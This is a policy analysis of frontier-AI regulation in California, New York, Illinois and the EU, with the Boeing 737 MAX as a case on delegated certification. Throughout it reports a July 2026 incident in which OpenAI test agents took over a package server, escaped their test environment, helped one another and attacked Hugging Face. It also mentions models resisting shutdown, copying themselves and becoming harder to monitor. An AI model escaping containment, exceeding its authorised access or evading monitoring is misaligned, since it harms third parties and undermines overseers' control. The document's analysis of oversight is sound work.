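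Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

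The shorter deadline of 48 hours could have mattered in July if the June takeover of OpenAI's package server had been reportable. An alarm went off on 27 June, and staff discovered the takeover on 5 July. Depending on whether the period ran from the alarm or the discovery, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, or on 20 July, a week after it ended. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June or 7 July, both before the attack began on 11 July.

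A report helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. The recommendations would let state officials order an immediate halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

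Developers would have to prepare for such an order by planning with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent specialists would test these plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to Al Bayan, the report admits that officials would struggle to stop a model already running on outside servers.

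The state would use its power to order a shutdown only when a company could not or would not act. In July OpenAI failed to stop its agents because it did not realise what they were doing until the attack was over, and California knew even less. The shutdown power would have been useless without an earlier report, so the wider reporting rule is probably more valuable. It is also easier for legislators to write, because they do not have to define an imminent catastrophe.

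The recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit this work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The report does not recommend an immediate limit, but AI Special Session, a campaign for faster legislation, wants one because it fears the danger will be clear only when it is too late. The campaign is right that governments react slowly, but officials do not yet have the figures they would need to choose a sensible limit, and requiring disclosure first would provide them.

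None of this is law. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue an order the following week to let agencies start preparing. He also said that four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and evaluations.

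Newsom had hoped for a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately. But the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

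Federal rules could replace part of California's system without an act of Congress. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, even if it didn't require any report to California. Hoefer writes that in October the White House put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. If California accepted the resulting standard, companies would avoid reporting twice, but the state might lose its own early warning of incidents.

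### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In 2025, New York's legislators passed a tougher bill than SB 53, with stiffer fines and coverage of models derived from the most advanced ones, San Francisco Public Press reported that September. Covering derived models addresses one known weakness of compute thresholds. The bill changed further before it was final.

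The main practical difference is New York's shorter deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If the takeover of OpenAI's package server had counted as an incident, and the 72 hours had started when staff discovered it on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. But no deadline applies unless the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

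## The European Union's AI Act: general duties in the law, detail written by experts

California's legislators wrote their own definition of a reportable incident, and state officials concluded that it did not cover the July break-in. The European Union's legislators left most such details to independent experts. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and ministers from the member states passed in 2024, contains a few short duties for developers of the most capable models. The experts then drafted a Code of Practice on how to carry them out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office, with advice from a panel of scientists.

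### Four duties and a threshold

Most of the act regulates uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Its chapter on general-purpose models binds developers however their customers use the model. Every such developer must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Article 3 defines this as risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the European market, and can spread through the products built on them. *Article 55*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on AI, reproduces the definition.

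Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Legislators needed little technical knowledge to write this list, because they did not say which tests to run or how much risk to accept.

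The legislators wrote one technical number into the Act. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may amend the threshold, but the Parliament or the ministers can block the change.

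The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, which partly makes up for the faults of such thresholds. The act's lower threshold also covers more models. Alder, the invented company, trained its small reasoning model with 2 × 10^25 operations, so the act covers it whether or not anyone counts the work of writing the practice problems. Birch's biology model is also above the threshold, but it might not be covered because it handles only protein sequences. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models, and the AI Office mainly looks for models that can generate language, images or video.

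### From one clause to a company's file

According to RGPD's *Article 55*, the second duty requires a developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It covers risks from developing, selling or using the model. The Code and the company supply the rest of the detail.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it settles about risk | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
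| AI Act | Parliament and ministers | That the developer must assess and reduce it | A new law |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | Which risks to study and what steps to take | A new draft, without a vote in Parliament |
| Safety framework | The developer | How much risk is acceptable | A decision by the developer, which must send the AI Office the new text |

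Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned the clause into a procedure:

1. The company lists the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. It describes how each risk could lead to harm.
3. It gathers evidence, including tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
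4. It compares the result with limits it has set in advance, leaving a margin for error.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again.

Suppose a company decides to accept at most one escape from its test environment in 10,000 runs of its AI agents. If it sees no escapes in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, when nothing goes wrong in n independent runs, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. The company would therefore need about 30,000 runs without an escape to support its limit. Even that would not be enough if the agents could help one another, as OpenAI's did in July, because the runs would no longer be independent.

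The one in 10,000 is invented, as the Code doesn't set a figure. A company could choose one in 100 and argue that this was safe enough, and the AI Office would have to judge the argument.

Under the Code, the company must also give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and normally a report on each model by the time of release. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. For the most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months. SB 53, by contrast, gives California's attorney general no right to see an unredacted framework on request. But the European report's deadline depends on release, so the report may arrive after the company has used the model internally for months.

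### How the experts wrote the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office had to organise the drafting and could invite developers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups to take part. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs and reported that more than 1,000 participants contributed. Nine of the 13 led the three working groups on safety. The chairs of those groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

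The expert chairs published drafts of the code of practice in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had worked on individual measures instead of making the parts fit together. That draft also included performance indicators for measuring compliance, which the third draft dropped.

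More importantly, the second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third put it on a list of risks they need only consider. Engineers can estimate how often a model discriminates, but deciding whether that matters enough to make assessment compulsory is a political judgment. The drafters made it without a vote in Parliament.

Participants also disagreed about the companies' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafters, including separate workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists those workshops among several ways to comment, including a survey open to other participants. Drafters had good reason to ask developers what was technically possible, but developers also had the most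 to gain from weaker rules. The change on discrimination does not prove that developers influenced the outcome, since many technical experts also wanted the Code to concentrate on catastrophes.

Companies were already familiar with much of the Code's content. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen developers. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not check whether the companies did what they wrote, so the Code could still require them to change their behaviour.

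### Who signed, and what refusal means

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

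A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has every duty in the act. Under *Article 55*, it must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. Meta, which refused, therefore has more freedom in how it assesses risk, but it must persuade officials that its method is good enough without relying on a text they have already approved. Signing gives a company limited protection, because only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a developer complies, and no such standard is ready for these duties.

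Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the act has some basis. Article 55 requires evaluation but not by outsiders, while the Code asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the AI Act required the use of external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. If officials treat the Code as the standard reading of the act, companies will find it hard to depart from the Code, even though it is supposed to be voluntary.

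### Powers and staff

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Before enforcement began in August, officials depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model earlier in 2026, but that talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos were more difficult. A Commission spokesman said that once enforcement started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

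The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model itself (Article 92), and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

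A further regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026 and adds the procedural detail. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company cannot study the tests and prepare for them. When it appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider whether that person had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months.

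The Commission can also order temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that a developer broke the law. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market. It does not mention halting a test or a training run, although the list of measures is not exhaustive.

Few people are available to do this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office would add 38 people to monitor companies. Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety. These figures cover different categories of staff, so their sum would be misleading. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few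 developers with the most capable models. Forty specialists might be enough to keep in regular contact with ten companies, but probably not to repeat their tests.

The European Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. No more than three may come from any one country. A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which lets the office request information, test the model or demand changes. A third of the members can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These powers let scientists raise concerns that officials have missed, but the Commission still decides whether to act.

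The Commission announced the panel only on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. The Commission has also given employees of AI companies a secure way to report violations. Firms that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and had also contacted several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert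 Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq and dpa call them binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU enforcement, a company usually doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so a developer that ignored even a simple request would risk a fine.

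*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. One of the questions was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Outsiders needed to ask OpenAI roughly this question before July.

On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, which parts of Europe were affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She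 added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

By early December 2026, the Commission had published no decision finding a developer of a general-purpose model in violation, fining one, or ordering one to change or withdraw a model, nor any other decision against such a developer. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and the Commission must give companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining them.

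### Whether the act covers an escaped test agent

The Commission may have trouble punishing anyone for the July break-in because it happened before enforcement began, although the duties already applied. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Many lawyers therefore think the act does not cover these incidents.

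A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply once a model got out and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it mentions risks that stem from a model's development. But that may only mean that a developer that sells a model must also consider what could go wrong while building it. The exception for real-world testing is a weak argument too, because it was written for companies that deliberately test a system on real people or in real workplaces. The Commission probably has its best case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling that model. But the model played only a small part in the attack, most of which came from a prototype never meant for sale. No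 court has ruled on the question.

Even if the official is right, the Commission could intervene only after an escape had affected Europe. It could not use the AI Act to make a company isolate its test servers beforehand or stop a test at the first alarm, so the law would have done little to help Hugging Face.

The reporting rules are more useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic followed them without settling the legal question. Both companies told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public, officials told Reuters (Foo, 2026). Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. If the June takeover of OpenAI's package server counted as a serious breach, and the five days ran from its discovery on 5 July, the report would have been due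 on 10 July. OpenAI's dates put the attack on Hugging Face one day after that deadline, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, puts the start of the attack on 9 July.

Unlike California's main clauses, the European category for cybersecurity breaches does not require an injury or $1 billion in damage. The act defines a serious incident by harms such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure, and the Code's drafters gave breaches a separate reporting deadline. People who study AI systems were probably more likely than legislators to think of singling out breaches. The drafters can also revise the category without a new law.

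### Who decides how much risk to accept

The Code's drafters both identified the dangers, which is mostly a task for specialists, and decided which ones companies must address, which is partly a task for the public. Cambridge and Britain had kept these tasks partly separate. In Britain, embryologists advised on when the primitive streak appears and Parliament voted on the 14-day limit, whereas the European Parliament never voted on the Code's four compulsory risks.

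The Commission could reply that elected politicians set the duties, chose this arrangement and can change it. Member states' representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates national governments, also endorsed the Code, and the published drafts gave the public more chance to object than a company's own safety framework usually does. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of tests, but it is weaker for discrimination, where the drafters changed what the public is protected from.

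The experts also left the most difficult choice open. The Code lets each company propose how many escapes or how much help with a weapon is acceptable. The AI Office can reject the proposal, so much depends on whether its staff know enough to see that 1,000 test runs without a failure prove little.

They may have few people to ask who did not help write the rules. Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung led working groups on the Code and now sit on the scientific panel. Anderljung also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, which recommended starting with general principles under close supervision. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, helped write the Carnegie study on how California should implement its law. Their experience makes them useful advisers, and panel members must declare their interests, but people who helped write the Code may be slow to notice its flaws.

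The companies may also gain more influence over the next version of the detail. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers want industry-led safety standards. If the EU formally adopted such standards, a company that met them would be presumed to comply with the act, which is more protection than the Code offers. A developer that helped write the standards could then comply by doing roughly what it already did.

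An open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The law lets the Commission demand a model's weights and hire its own evaluators to do this, but the Commission has not announced that it has used these powers.

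Officials also have political reasons to hesitate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, Soares reported. Most developers of systemic-risk models are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute, which technical advisers could not settle.

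## Illinois's audit law, California's verifiers and the Boeing 737 MAX

The European Commission may bring in outside evaluators when it wants to examine a model. Illinois law requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A legislature that requires audits does not have to know how to test a model or employ people who do, but it does have to make sure that the auditor is competent and has no reason to overlook a problem.

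### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Much of the act follows California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and the four kinds of reportable incident. Of the three state laws that AEI compares, only the Illinois act requires an audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

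The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose its auditor, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience hiring specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result.

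The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section repeats SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal risks, and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the company writes its own framework, the auditor is largely checking whether the company has kept its own promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do their jobs.

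It is less clear whether the auditor checks that the company has reported its incidents, because the duty to report them is in a different section. The drafters may have thought the audit covered it, since they let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois one only if the federal standard also requires audits of incident reporting.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep no copies. These precautions are sensible for documents that would help a thief steal a model, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later what it saw. The act mentions materials but not models, so the auditor may have no right to run its own tests. By contrast, evaluators working for the European Commission can demand a model's weights.

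State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even when officials ask for access, the developer may remove anything that would endanger its trade secrets or cybersecurity, though it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. A finding that many test runs shared one credential, as at OpenAI, concerns cybersecurity, so the company could redact it before any official read the report, even if it were the most important finding.

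The auditor must recommend improvements if it finds a material deviation from the act, but the developer has no duty to make them. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives no official the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

Such an audit might have helped before the July break-in. OpenAI seldom used its monitoring software on research runs. If the company had promised in its framework to monitor every run, an auditor who compared the promise with the practice should have noticed the difference. Without that promise, the auditor could have approved the company's conduct. A yearly audit also couldn't have done anything about the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

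### California's registered auditors and voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the people who audit AI companies, and SB 813, which lets some of them earn official recognition.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit systems they helped to design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for what is being audited. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's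 rules instead.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules before passing the act. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so someone could sign a lenient report and apply to the company a few days later. The act improves on the Illinois law in one respect by requiring the auditor to list what it could not examine and any important gaps in its access, but the auditor doesn't have to give this report to anyone but the company.

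SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI. By January 2028 the same agency must decide how auditors qualify and how they can lose their status, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants propose their own tests and measures. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the agency knowledge it lacks and gives the companies a say in who checks them. The auditors report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any company.

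Using a verifier is voluntary, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. A company would benefit mainly if it were sued over harm caused by its AI. An audit that met a recognised standard would then be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, which gave a developer immunity from civil claims if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified its model. A later version would have set up a state commission to publish both minimum and more demanding standards, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature removed the immunity and the commission. California now has rules for auditors but no law requiring frontier developers to undergo audits, although the recommendations Newsom released in November would add one.

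MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both acts but said they would prefer federal rules. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that California was setting up an auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. The objection is stronger against Illinois, where the first audits are due a year before California opens its register. California's acts are partly an attempt to build the infrastructure that BSA says is missing. Virginia and Connecticut have begun their own pilot programmes or working groups.

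### Private regulators under a state licence

SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea, in which private bodies do the regulating and the state regulates them. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts behind California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their version, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks their results and can take away the licence of any that fails.

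Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme in which a private body would certify that a developer had met "a heightened standard of care". In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer under tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury. Claims under consumer-protection and civil-rights law would still be allowed. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source.

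Under both proposals, legislators have to choose an aim, decide who may do the checking and say what happens to a checker who does it badly. They can do this without understanding how a model works, and they can borrow many of the conflict-of-interest rules from accounting. Private bodies can pay the salaries specialists command and change a test without waiting for a vote. Ball adds that a private body could pass safety methods between rival developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share them directly.

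Ball's reward may be too small to attract anyone. If a developer expects lawsuits over customers' misuse to cost it $5 million a year, and certification costs $20 million, it will stay out. If it expects the lawsuits to cost $50 million, it will join, but some people it would have compensated will get nothing. The shield applies only to misuse by customers, so it would not have affected a claim by Hugging Face.

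Hadfield and Clark avoid the problem of incentives by making participation compulsory, but their scheme depends on the state being able to measure outcomes. Their example is commercial drones, whose failures can be counted. If no catastrophe has happened yet, two private regulators could have the same perfect record even though one was far more careless. A legislature could choose something more frequent to measure, such as how often a company's agents enter other people's computers. It would then need honest incident reports, and a regulator could improve its figures by searching less thoroughly for incidents.

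### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that reports a serious flaw may lose the client. Suppose an audit firm has four clients, each worth $20 million to it over the years, and finds a flaw at one of them. If reporting the flaw gives the firm an even chance of losing that client, reporting it costs the firm $10 million on average. Suppose also that the state re-examines one audit in ten and strikes off any firm that hid a flaw. Hiding the flaw then carries a 10% chance of losing all $80 million, an average loss of $8 million, so the firm does better by keeping quiet. If the state re-examines one audit in five, the average loss from hiding the flaw is $16 million, and the firm does better by reporting it.

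The figures are invented, but the problem could be worse for frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor would lose much of its market by losing one as a client. The state might also hesitate to disqualify an auditor when few others can do the work.

Evidence from another industry suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when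 it was really above. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

Gujarat's checkers could take a second reading from the same chimney, but AI auditors have no comparable measurement because specialists disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from finance, where accountants have spent decades agreeing on what sound financial records look like. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, conclude that the act "describes a profession that does not exist".

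This is a serious objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to what Illinois asks of them. If a company promises in its framework that staff will monitor all research runs, an auditor can sample 200 runs and count how many the staff monitored. An ordinary accounting firm could do much of this with help from a few specialists, but it could not judge whether the promise was good enough.

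The advocacy group ARI bases its proposal for a federal law on this distinction. The law would eventually let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its framework, but only government examiners could decide whether the framework was adequate. ARI thinks no healthy market in verification exists yet, so the government would do all the work itself at first. This would avoid relying on auditors whom the companies choose, but it would require the in-house experts that audits were supposed to make unnecessary.

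### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer's own employees check its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner, and it has long delegated part of this work because it has too few engineers to inspect everything. For decades it appointed engineers who worked for the manufacturers but reported directly to the FAA. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system in which it ran its own certification unit. Boeing chose the unit's members, who acted on the FAA's behalf but reported to Boeing's managers.

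About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this unit, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016. Each plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in certain manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time. In Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, a false reading triggered the software repeatedly and the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

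In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the MCAS software. The company had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might bring more scrutiny and more training. A member of the certification unit agreed.

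The committee's most telling evidence was a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four members of the certification unit knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this when they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from the unit said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee called the unit's position "conflicted" because the unit's members worked for Boeing but were supposed to represent the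 FAA.

### What Congress changed and what remains uncertain

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms to address what had gone wrong with MCAS. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and give members an adviser at the agency they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the assessment of a new critical feature.

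They have not fully solved the problem of independence. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for instance through their pay.

The 737 MAX crashes do not show that delegation makes flying dangerous. The FAA and its predecessors have delegated in some form since the 1920s, while air travel became far safer. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should continue to delegate. The House committee examined one aircraft, chosen because it had crashed, so its findings cannot show how often delegation fails.

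Government engineers might also have missed the error. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Despite this evidence and its legal power to act, the agency made the bad decision to let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

The Boeing case is therefore a limited guide to whether Illinois's audits will succeed or fail. An Illinois auditor is an outside firm with no financial stake in the developer beyond its fee, so it should be more independent than a Boeing engineer whose salary and career depend on the company. But Boeing's engineers had detailed rules and established tests, and independent investigators examined the crashes and published their findings. AI auditors will have very little of this support, so aviation's good record under delegation is weak evidence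 that AI audits will work.

### Four choices that decide whether an audit binds

| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Boeing's unit before the 2020 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The developer | The company, from 2029 among registered auditors | Boeing |
| Who pays | The developer | The company | Boeing |
| Who sees the evidence | The auditor sees it in full, and the state gets a redacted report | The auditor, who reports to the company | The unit's members, and the FAA if Boeing told it or it asked |
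| Who can act on a failure | The attorney general can seek a fine | The state can strike off the auditor | The FAA could withhold approval or ground the aircraft |

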